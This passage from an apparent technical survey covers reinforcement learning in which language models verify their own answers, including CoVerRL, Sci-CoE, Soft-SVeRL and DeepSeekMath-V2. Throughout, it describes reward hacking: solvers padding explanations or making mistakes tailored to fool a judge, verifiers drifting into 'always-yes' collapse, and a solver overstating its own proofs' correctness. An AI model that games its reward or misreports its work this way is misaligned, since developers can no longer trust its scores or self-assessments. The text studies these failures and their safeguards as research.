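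Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the labels came from a single vote by the untrained model and then stayed fixed. The solver reached a similar accuracy, so continually updating the labels brought no clear benefit in their experiment. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented the collapse over three passes through the data. The researchers could identify these problems without an answer key by measuring how often the untrained model's answers agreed. Training on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024 also caused no collapse, presumably because the model's answers to each problem soon all agreed and it stopped learning, as in the last row of the table.

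### A verifier trained on the votes

*CoVerRL* adds a verifier to catch wrong answers that win the vote. One network solves, judges and corrects:

1. The network writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the draft label.
2. It judges up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. Unless more than half of the verdicts are "correct", the program drops the problem.
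3. If the problem stays in, the network also judges a solution with the rarest answer, the same number of times. It earns a reward for accepting the majority solutions and for rejecting the rare one.
4. After each verdict of "wrong", it writes six revised solutions, which earn a reward if they reach the majority answer.
5. A single GRPO update covers all three kinds of output.

In the divisor example, the verifier would judge the seven solutions that answer 6. If four of its verdicts are "wrong", the problem is dropped from training. If only three are, the problem stays, and training penalises those three verdicts even though they are correct.

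The loop therefore never rewards the verifier for rejecting a majority answer. The verifier learns what to reject only from rare answers, and must apply that to common ones. There is some evidence that it does. During training, the share of wrong answers that the Qwen3-1.7B verifier caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of right ones. If 75% of the labels are right to begin with, filtering at the later rates should raise that to 85%, close to the 88% that *CoVerRL* reports.

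The solver improved too. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points over TTRL include the benefit of self-correction. On first attempts, the gain over TTRL is 2.7 to 3.8 points, and voting alone accounts for 60% to 83% of the improvement over the untrained models.

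Some of that lead comes from a different setting in the training algorithm. GRPO's clipping limited increases in a token's relative probability to 20% in the TTRL runs but 28% in the CoVerRL runs. With the limit at 20% for both, the lead for Qwen3-1.7B shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.3. However, TTRL collapsed with the 28% limit, so part of the verifier's benefit may be that it prevents collapse at that limit.

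A much simpler filter, which drops problems on which the top answer had less than 20% of the votes, also raised TTRL's average for the same model, from 33.1 to 35.2, more than halfway to 36.9. But its effect on the accuracy of the labels faded during training, as the divisor example would suggest, since a wrong answer with 14 of 16 votes passes any reasonable threshold.

The verifier's accuracy on the solver's answers is hard to interpret because it depends on how often the solver is right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging its own MATH-500 answers rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, but by then 76.8% of those answers were right, so accepting all of them would have scored about 77%. On AIME 2024, where 14.6% of its answers were right, its verdicts were 58.8% accurate, while rejecting every answer would have scored about 85%. A set of maths comparisons from RewardBench is a better test because it does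 not depend on how good the solver is. All three models gained between 9 and 12 points there, so they seem to have learned something about judging beyond matching their own votes.

As in Chen and colleagues' study, the balance between right and wrong examples mattered. When the CoVerRL team combined majority votes with an earlier self-correction method that lacked this balance and used a different training algorithm, the verifier came to reject almost everything. Llama's accuracy after correction fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

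### When the verifier knows better than the vote

Li and colleagues measured how much more accurate labels become when a verifier helps to choose them. On problems where the votes were widely split, the verifier improved the labels by up to slightly more than five points. It made almost no difference at middling levels of agreement, and none where agreement was high. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, therefore treats problems differently according to the share of 64 votes that the top answer receives:

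| Top answer's share | Label for the solver | Training for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | The most popular of five candidates that passes more than half of its checks | Judging the candidates against that label |
| 40% to 60% | The majority answer | None |
| 60% or more | The majority answer | Judging the top candidates against the majority answer |

The verifier checks each candidate eight times. In each check, it receives the answer without the reasoning, substitutes it into the problem and looks for a contradiction. If no candidate passes in the lowest zone, the method skips the problem.

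Suppose 20 of the 64 votes are for 6 divisors, 15 are for 12, and the rest are scattered. If 6 passes three of its eight checks and 12 passes seven, 12 can become the label despite getting fewer votes. *CoVerRL* could at best have dropped this problem. But if 6 gets 40 votes, or 63%, the method trains the verifier to accept 6 and reject 12. Such confident mistakes may be rare on average, but a vote cannot correct them, and here they go directly into the verifier's training.

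The verifier seems to have contributed less than another part of the method, a reward for solutions of unusual length. Li and colleagues gave this reward only in the highest zone and only to solutions that matched the majority answer, to keep the model from repeating one short template. The next table averages their results for Qwen3-4B-Base over five benchmarks:

| Training | Right on one attempt | At least one right in 16 |
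|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 62.8 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 32.9 | 50.5 |
| Vote, aiming for one right answer per group | 35.8 | 57.1 |
| The same, with a verifier | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| The same, with a verifier and the length reward | 42.3 | 68.8 |
| Answer key | 44.7 | 68.9 |

Adding the verifier improved single attempts by 1.2 points, and adding the length reward improved them by another 5.3. The order may matter, since encouraging variety could be riskier when labels are less reliable, and none of these runs combined the length reward with the vote alone. The second row also shows that plain voting improved single attempts by about one point but lowered the chance of finding a right answer in 16 attempts by more than 12 points.

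### What a frozen verifier costs

Both studies also tested whether the verifier has to keep learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the CoVerRL ablations give these averages:

| Version | First attempt | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Filtering, but no training in judging | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| Training in judging, but no filtering | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Both | 36.9 | 38.7 |

An untrained verifier was almost useless as a filter. Filtering with a trained one added 2.3 points on first attempts, which is direct evidence that better verdicts gave the solver better rewards. The third row suggests that practice in judging and correcting also helps by itself, through the shared weights.

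Freezing the verifier did more harm in Li and colleagues' experiments than in the toy loop, where an unchanged verifier merely stopped helping. As the first section described, their frozen verifier made more errors as the solver changed, while a jointly trained one made fewer. With the verifier frozen, the solver lost most of its gain on AIME 2025, and its chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts on that test fell from 47.0% to 28.8%. The solver also did worse on all five benchmarks in the comparison.

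The fall in the jointly trained verifier's error rate is harder to interpret. Part of it came from learning the required output format. The verifier also learned from pseudo-labels that were only about 70% correct by the end, so it is hard to see how its error rate against the true answers could have become negligible. The measured error may partly reflect disagreement with the vote, in which case a verifier could lower it by learning to make the same mistakes as the solver. Li and colleagues also report a false positive ratio of about 0.6 even after they increased the penalty for accepting wrong answers. If this is the fraction of wrong answers accepted, the verifier was still a weak filter. The benchmark scores do not have this problem, so they are better evidence for joint training.

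These results are compatible with the success of fixed labels in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. A stored label is an answer to compare with, and its correctness doesn't change as the solver does. If the label is wrong, the solver can only learn to copy it. A frozen verifier, however, has to judge whatever the solver writes next, so the solver can learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

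### Agreement among different checks

*Sci-CoE* applies voting to science questions, but the votes come from checks instead of repeated answers. One network writes both the solutions and the instructions for checking them, such as to test a physical property or calculate backwards from the result. A much larger fixed model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, applies every check to every solution and records a pass or fail.

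The first stage uses 4,000 questions with known answers. The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. A check's reward is the share of wrong solutions it rejects, but the reward becomes negative if the check also rejects a right one. The second stage uses 18,000 or 30,000 questions without answers. A solution's reward is now the share of checks it passes, and the checks are rewarded as if any solution that passes at least 80% of them were right.

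Without an answer key, the verifier has a safe option. Rejecting a single "right" solution makes a check's reward negative, whereas a trivial check, such as whether the solution states a final answer, risks nothing. If all the checks are trivial, every solution passes and gets the same reward, so the solver stops learning. *Sci-CoE* tries to prevent this with a geometric reward. A separate model turns each check into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and the check then earns

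reward = consistency + 0.5 × reliability + 0.5 × diversity

Consistency is the reward from the first stage, with the 80% rule in place of the answer key. Reliability is 1 − d/d_max, where d is the check's distance from the average of all the checks and d_max is the largest such distance. It discourages checks that have little to do with the question. For diversity, the program projects the points onto a plane and rewards a check if its direction from the average differs from those of the other checks.

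The argument for diversity is statistical. If each of M checks is wrong with probability ε and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average verdict is

ε(1 − ε)/M × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

For 16 checks, the factor in square brackets is 1 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 8.5, so the 16 checks are worth only about two independent ones. If the correlation is 1, adding more checks doesn't help.

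The argument is sound, but the reward measures how the checks are worded, not whether their errors are independent. Two checks can read very differently and rely on the same wrong formula. A misconception that most of the checks share would also lie near the average and so count as reliable. Both geometric terms also depend only on relative positions, so neither would change if all the checks became ten times more alike but kept the same arrangement. The reward therefore cannot reliably prevent the near-copies it is meant to discourage.

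Accuracy nevertheless rose from stage to stage in most cases:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Stage 1 | Stage 2, 18,000 questions | Stage 2, 30,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 57.4 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 63.2 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU-Pro | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA-Diamond | 30.8 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
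| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 61.6 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 71.2 | 74.2 | 73.7 | 74.8 |

The gains on GPQA-Diamond look larger, but the test has only 198 questions, so four points is about eight questions. On MMLU-Pro, a much larger test of many subjects, the total gain is between 1.1 and 1.6 points. On three judging benchmarks, Qwen3-8B improved by one point or less. The geometric reward did better than plain consensus on every benchmark in the team's comparison.

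It is hard to credit the loop with these gains because training also relied on two sources of outside information. The first is the set of 4,000 labelled answers. Models that skipped the labelled stage did much worse, and on several benchmarks scored below the untrained model, although 400 answers were enough for some initial improvement. The second is the fixed judge, which is far larger than the models it trains. It can probably recognise many wrong solutions even when a check is poor, so the solver may be learning as much from the judge as from its own checks. The same judge model graded the answers on a physics benchmark where *Sci-CoE* reports further gains.

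### Last round's solver as the judge

*RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver from one round as the frozen verifier for the next. The task is to find the part of an aerial image that meets a request, such as a place where a helicopter could land in an emergency. The solver, Qwen3-VL-8B, draws a box. A program crops the image to that box plus a small margin, and the verifier estimates the probability that the crop satisfies the request. The reward is this probability, minus a penalty if the box is too large.

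The case for self-judging rests on the claim that checking a region is easier than finding one. Yao and colleagues report that the untrained model found the right region 43.9% of the time, but scored 66.7% when it judged correct regions. That comparison proves little, since a verifier that always answered yes would score 100%. Their later test is more convincing. The verifier gave an average probability of 86% to correct boxes, 35% to boxes shifted away from the target and 9% to images without a target.

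An external verifier with 72 billion parameters trained the first solver, and six rounds of self-judging followed. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true region is at least half of the area that the two cover together:

| Stage | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.9% | 48.1% |
| External verifier | 65.4% | 65.1% |
| Self-judging, round 1 | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Self-judging, round 6 | 70.0% | 71.3% |
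| RemoteReasoner, trained on human-drawn boxes | 66.5% | 68.1% |

Accuracy rose in every round after the first, with the largest gains early on. The sixth round added only 0.2 points on the validation set and 0.5 on the test set. Accuracy in round one was lower than that of the solver it supposedly started from, so either the first round of self-judging reduced accuracy or the numbered rounds began from a different model.

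Most of the improvement didn't need an evolving verifier. When the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B served as the fixed verifier for a copy of itself, the solver reached 64.2% on the test set, gaining 16 of the eventual 23 points. The later rounds may have added the other seven because the verifier improved or because the solver trained for longer. A run of the same total length with one fixed verifier would separate these explanations, but Yao and colleagues do not report one.

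They attribute the plateau to limited data. In a second experiment, they doubled the number of training requests at each step, and both the verifier and the solver kept improving. But all these requests came from the original dataset, so the pool presumably never grew beyond what the six-round experiment had used. The result therefore shows only that more data help up to that size.

### Labels outside the reward

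A loop that doesn't use correct answers in its rewards can still depend on them to choose its settings, such as when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse on DAPO by using labels for 1% of the problems, about 170, to decide when to stop early. This works because accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on every test set. The sudden jump in the reward might serve as a warning that needs no labels, but it comes after the damage has begun.

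In Li and colleagues' method, labels probably influenced the boundaries at 40% and 60%, which follow from a measurement of where the verifier beats the vote. That measurement required the true answers. RemoteZero's test accuracy was 71.3% with a 15% margin around each box, but 68.8% with a 10% margin and 68.2% with a 20% margin. Choosing the best margin requires labelled images and adds 2.5 to 3.1 points, nearly as much as RemoteZero's 3.2-point lead over the solver trained on human-drawn boxes.

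The length of training also limits what the stable runs can show. *CoVerRL* made two passes through the MATH training problems, and in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment plain voting on MATH collapsed only after more than two passes. The verifier may have prevented a collapse, or the run may have ended too early for one to occur. Li and colleagues made one pass through 14,000 problems drawn from DAPO, more than the 6,400 to 9,600 after which Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO. When Li and colleagues used plain voting, the share of correct rewards eventually dropped to about 40%, while with the full method it stayed at about 80%. This is better evidence that such a loop can keep working past the point where voting alone fails, though the models differ and the run ended after one pass.

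## Experiments in which the loop collapses

When the solver and verifier share weights, training can fail in a way that it can't with separate models, because an update can raise the network's reward just by making its verdicts more lenient. Suppose a user asks for a packing list of exactly five items that mentions an umbrella and stays under 50 words, and the solver's list has only four items but meets the other two requirements. A verifier that checks each requirement separately should score it 2/3. An update that makes the network more likely to say "yes" can raise the score to 1 while the list still has four items.

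As with URPO, GRPO does not reward general leniency directly, because it only compares answers within a group. But each solver update also changes the weights that produce the verdicts, and nothing in the solver's reward counteracts a drift towards leniency.

### A verifier that drifts towards "yes"

*Soft-SVeRL*, a paper from Cohere, reports a collapse of this kind in the company's model Command R7B. A second model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B then responded to the prompt and judged its own responses item by item, and the share of items it marked as satisfied determined the reward. The researchers tested the solver on IFEval, 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, so the scores did not depend on a model's judgement.

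Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The team calls this "always-yes collapse". However, GRPO stops changing the solver once the verifier approves everything, so much of the 19-point loss presumably happened before that, while the verdicts still differed but often favoured worse answers. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model might have slowed the decline, but the team trained without it.

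Another run suggests that the shared weights caused much of the decline. When the team used the initial model as a fixed verifier, the solver scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost the same as its starting score. However, this run had only half as many steps as the earlier one.

### How much the safeguards recover

The proposed fix has three parts:

- The network judges each checklist item three or eight times, and the item passes if at least 75% of the verdicts are "yes".
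- The network practises judging on examples with known labels, and on its own recent answers, which it labels by its own votes. With eight votes, six or more count as "yes" and three or fewer as "no", and the program discards the cases in between.
- If an answer fails any item, a penalty makes the "yes" verdicts on that answer less likely.

The penalty is blunt. If the verifier rejects the packing list for having four items, the penalty also discourages the two correct "yes" verdicts about the umbrella and the word limit. This may be why a weaker penalty worked better:

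| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% | |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% | 0.9 |
| Weaker penalty | 75.6% | 0.8 |
| Recent answers added | 76.3% | 0.7 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0% | 0.8 |

Each gain amounts to about four prompts, and the team reports each version's result at the best of several learning rates. Every version includes both the labelled examples and the penalty, so the comparison does not show which of them prevents collapse. These runs were also only a quarter as long as the one that lost 19 points, so the safeguards might still fail with more training.

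The same solver did much better with separate verifiers. After 200 steps it reached 82.4% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Both are larger than Command R7B, so their advantage may come from greater ability as well as separate weights.

### Exploiting the judge and changing it

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) measured the two routes separately in a model that draws images and judges whether they match a description. In one set of runs, a frozen copy of the judge supplied the reward. In the other, the judge shared the weights being trained, but the reward could affect the judge only through the generator's updates.

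The score on GenEval, a test of how well images follow their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the loss came from images that exploited the judge's existing blind spots. Sharing weights also damaged the judge. Chen and Pan repeatedly tested both judges on the same pairs of good and bad images. The frozen judge preferred the good image about 81% of the time, while the shared judge's rate fell to 63% (chance is 50%).

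Updating the judge on its own verdicts did not solve the problem. Over five rounds, Chen and Pan trained the generator for 2,000 steps against a frozen judge, then retrained the judge on current images that it had labeled itself. Each update briefly improved the judge's agreement with a panel of outside image judges, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. To fix this, they froze the judge after a short warm-up and had the outside panel score one image in 16. On two benchmarks and with two different generators, this worked better than using outside judges for every image.

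Freezing the scorer is not always safer than updating it. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that rewarded a model's confidence in its own answers. The solver began to exploit a frozen scorer near step 100, while a continually updated scorer remained stable for 150 steps. However, similar rewards collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

### Seven kinds of flawed verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where the true quality of every output can be computed, which is not possible in most training runs. An access-control program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The solver, Qwen3-4B, explains which features caused the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the team could compute every smallest set of features that settles a decision. An explanation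 scores well if it cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

The team trained the solver for 150 steps against seven kinds of deliberately flawed verifier, while the exact checker scored every output without influencing those runs. The solver started with a true score of 73.1 out of 100. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs:

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
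|---|---|
| Exact checker, for comparison | 83.8, 90.5 |
| Rewards reasons sufficient for the decision, however many | 66.7, 63.9 |
| Rewards relevant reasons and ignores irrelevant ones | 69.2 |
| Checks only the decision | 71.4 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 82.1 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 67.8, 64.8 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 64.1 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 87.5, 84.0 |
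| Confuses related features | 84.4, 80.6 |
| Language model that reads the explanation | 86.5 |

Two verifiers ignored irrelevant reasons, and the solver exploited this by padding its explanations. In one run, the average number of features it cited rose from about five to nearly nine. On cases kept out of training, the first of these verifiers gave a score of 94 when the true score was 67.

The verifier that checked only the decision usually gave equal rewards within a group, because the solver almost always stated the decision correctly. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

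The solver still improved with 5% random errors, but with 15% or 30% it ended up worse than it began. Arunkumar and colleagues say that random errors merely dilute the training signal, which fits only the 5% run. The rates are higher than they sound because they apply to each of ten features. At 15%, about 80% of explanations contain at least one mistake.

The last three verifiers did little harm. They usually still ranked the better explanation higher, and GRPO learns from score differences within a group. The verifier that lacked a rule gave scores more than 30 points too low on average, yet the solver trained with it did about as well as the one trained with the exact checker.

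The team repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. In all ten runs with the verifier that rewarded any sufficient set of reasons, the solver ended with a lower score than one trained with the exact checker. But the gap was only 2 to 10 points, compared with 22 in the original experiment, and the team could not explain why it was smaller. None of the verifiers learned during training, so these results are about solvers exploiting a fixed verifier, not about how a verifier changes.

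### Lenient and strict verifiers

The study recommends a strict verifier over a lenient one if developers have to choose. It estimates that lenient verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones that misrank answers equally often, after allowing for steps that produced no update. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 7.3. The repeat experiment gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval of 1.0 to 10.5.

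Allowing for missing updates makes a large difference. In a test before training, the verifier that ignored irrelevant reasons chose the worse explanation 13% of the time, and the one that misread 15% of features did so 14% of the time. They also led to similar losses relative to the exact checker, 18 points for the first and 19 to 22 points for the second. The lenient verifier caused its loss in half as many updates, but a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps would see little difference.

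An experiment on arithmetic supports strict verifiers more clearly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained solvers that started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an exact verifier. Verifiers that consistently rejected some correct answers mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic.

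Verifiers that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, and the solver's accuracy levelled off. When it accepted certain other errors, accuracy fell close to zero because those answers came from a bad method, which the solver then adopted. The initial false positive rate predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted errors but produced worse solvers, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

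Suppose a solver is right 20% of the time. A lenient verifier accepts all its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, while a strict verifier accepts half the right answers and no wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the lenient verifier accepts 40, but half of them are wrong, so training on them reinforces mistakes. The strict verifier accepts only 10, all of them right. If the solver generates eight answers per problem, the strict verifier rejects all eight for about 43% of problems, compared with less than 2% for the lenient one. Those problems provide no training signal, so the computation spent on them is wasted.

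One verifier in *RL Tango* came to reject every answer. Even a strict verifier has to accept some correct answers on every kind of problem.

Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact checker every tenth step largely restored learning in runs that had levelled off. In a collapsing run, this only slowed the decline, and they had to use the checker every second step to prevent the decline.

### Mistakes that both roles share

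A network that thinks the number of divisors is the product of the exponents will answer 6 for 72. If it uses the same method to check, it will also approve 6. Suppose the solver gets 20% of problems wrong and the verifier misjudges 20% of them. With independent errors, both would fail on 4% of problems. For an error rate p and a correlation ρ between the errors, the share is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

This gives 12% if ρ is 0.5 and 20% if ρ is 1. On these problems, the verifier's approval makes the solver more likely to repeat its mistake. If the verifier's next training labels also come from its own verdicts, the verifier becomes more likely to approve the mistake again. More rounds of training won't expose the mistake if neither the solver nor the verifier ever flags it.

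Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B to solve school maths problems from GSM8K, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The solver had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

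On a smaller set of problems, the original, frozen judge accepted 65% of the solver's wrong answers before training and 89% after one round. Since this judge could not have become more lenient, the increase came from the solver, which had learned to make mistakes that looked right to the judge.

Zhou cut the judge's false positive rate from 72% to 1% by having it commit to its own answer before using the solver's. However, the judge could work out the right answer to about 93% of these problems, while the solver had to answer without reasoning. If a judge's own answer does not depend on the solver's, its false positive rate cannot exceed the share of these problems it gets wrong. That limit is low here, at about 7%, but a judge that got half the problems wrong could still share many of the solver's mistakes.

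### The same model or a different one

Lu and colleagues found that choosing a verifier from another model family helps. However, different models also share mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the solver's wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, even though the solver had never trained against it. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed after training.

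*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how much shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, made errors with an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

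On the same benchmark, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as different Gemini models did, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Both studies found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent information by mixing frontier models with weaker open ones, but a majority vote of the three frontier models alone was right slightly more often (93.3% against 91.5%), so a dissimilar verifier also has to be accurate enough to be useful.

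A solver can sometimes learn nearly as much from judging itself as from a larger judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on open-ended medical, scientific and research questions. The model did almost as well with itself as judge as it did with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or a 30B Qwen3 model. *Soft-SVeRL* instead found a large advantage for outside verifiers, but the two papers' tasks and reward methods differ too much to identify why their results conflict.

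### Warning signs to log

The acceptance rate and the reward can rise because the solver is right more often or because the verifier accepts more of its right or wrong answers. Only the first means the solver has improved. Developers therefore need to compare the reward throughout the run with the solver's accuracy on problems that have known answers and never enter training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), solvers eventually earned almost the maximum reward from every judge that trained them, so the reward alone could not show which had improved. Scores from a separate, stronger judge showed severe reward hacking when the training judges did not reason before scoring, but steady improvement when they did. But the stronger judge was also a language model and could have shared some of the training judges' biases.

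The false positive rate should come from the solver's current answers, because a verifier can remain accurate on old mistakes and miss new ones. Two further tests help to locate the problem:

| Test | Likely meaning of a rising false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Current verifier on old answers | The verifier has become more lenient |
| Original verifier on current answers | The solver's mistakes have become harder to detect |

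The second result is a warning if accuracy has stopped rising. Otherwise it may be harmless, because an improving solver stops making obvious mistakes first. The test also needs enough wrong answers at each check. With 200, a rise from 20% to 30% would probably stand out from chance, but a solver that is right 80% of the time has to write about 1,000 answers to produce 200 wrong ones.

The acceptance rate can be measured without an answer key. A rate near 0% or 100% means that most groups give no training signal, so the share of such groups is also worth logging. An average can hide a collapse, as it would in *V1* when the verifier gave every program a middling score. The spread of scores would show this kind of collapse.

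Falling agreement with an outside judge is another warning sign of collapse, but not proof of it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a programming model's judgements with those of Kimi K2.5 every ten training steps. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat while the model continued to improve. As a judge, the model only had to choose between solutions that had already passed every test, which limited the harm its judgements could do.

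Falling answer diversity is a useful warning when the reward comes from a majority vote, but it is less useful for detecting other failures. In Chen and Pan's experiment, image quality fell while diversity stayed high, at 0.91 with the frozen judge and 0.85 with the shared one. A different reward, based on how well the model could remove noise from its own images, cut diversity to about 0.6 but hardly changed the GenEval score.

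Developers should also track any feature that the verifier ignores and the solver could inflate. The padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' study cited more features but used fewer words, so a check on length would have missed them. In tests on real access policies, the padding solver had the highest overall score, because citing nearly everything barely lowered the score there. The padding showed up only in the share of its cited reasons that were relevant, which tied for the lowest of any version.

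## A large system built on the loop: DeepSeekMath-V2

Most of the loops described so far ran on models with fewer than ten billion parameters and on questions with short answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that DeepSeek ran on a model with 671 billion parameters and on mathematical proofs, which have no answer key. The paper's first author also led *DeepSeekMath* and is not the Shao of *Spurious Rewards*.

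### Why proofs need a trained verifier

A problem might ask for a proof that every whole number that is not a perfect square has an even number of divisors. The problem already states the conclusion, so a sound proof and a faulty one both end with it. Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof with certainty, but only if it is written in a formal language. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for formal proofs, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) but needed a great deal of computation. DeepSeek wanted a model that writes proofs in ordinary language, so it needed another model to judge them.

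Training on final answers had not produced a good judge of proofs, since it also rewards faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They have almost no generation-verification gap, meaning they are hardly better at checking proofs than at writing them, so they gain little from selecting among their own proofs.

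Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found a similar weakness when they tested a range of models on contest proofs. Weak and strong models accepted about the same share of correct proofs but differed widely in the share of flawed proofs they caught, so a proof verifier mainly has to learn to find errors.

### From expert scores to a verifier

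DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward under GRPO is

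reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 receives a reward of 0.5. Like the first version of *V1*'s reward, this one gives at least half the maximum for a middling score, whatever score the experts gave, although Shao and colleagues report no collapse like the one in *V1*.

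*DeepSeekMath-V2* identifies another weakness, which is that a verifier can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it describes do not exist. The same weakness allowed *RL Tango*'s verifier to miscount the solutions itself when it rejected a wrong answer.

The remedy is a meta-verifier, which judges the verifier's analysis instead of the proof. Experts scored a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and its rating then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

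reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's rating

The verifier now earns no reward for giving the right score for an invented reason if the meta-verifier rates its analysis 0. Its retraining also included meta-verification, so one network could do both jobs. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

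The meta-verifier that measured that rise had also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement may come from analyses that match the meta-verifier's biases. But this meta-verifier learned from expert ratings, whereas the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had no outside labels and soon favoured whichever judgement gave the higher score.

Invented faults are a problem, at least in smaller models. Huang and colleagues found that 18 of 20 rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B of proofs that human graders considered correct rested on a misunderstanding. Only two of 20 such rejections by GPT-5 did, and in nine others GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed. A verifier that learns from expert labels therefore loses reward each time it finds a serious fault that the experts overlooked.

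### Rewarding proofs and honest self-assessment

The solver starts as a copy of the trained verifier and learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. At first, when the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well:

reward = format × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q]

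Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the solver's own score, and q is a rating of the self-assessment from the meta-verification step. If the format is right and q is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The solver receives a reward of 0.24 if it correctly marks its own proof as failed, and 0 if it marks a failed proof as correct. A correct proof still receives a much higher reward, so the solver does best to find and repair faults before it finishes. The second term can also provide a training signal on problems where every proof in the group scores 0, since the self-assessments may still differ.

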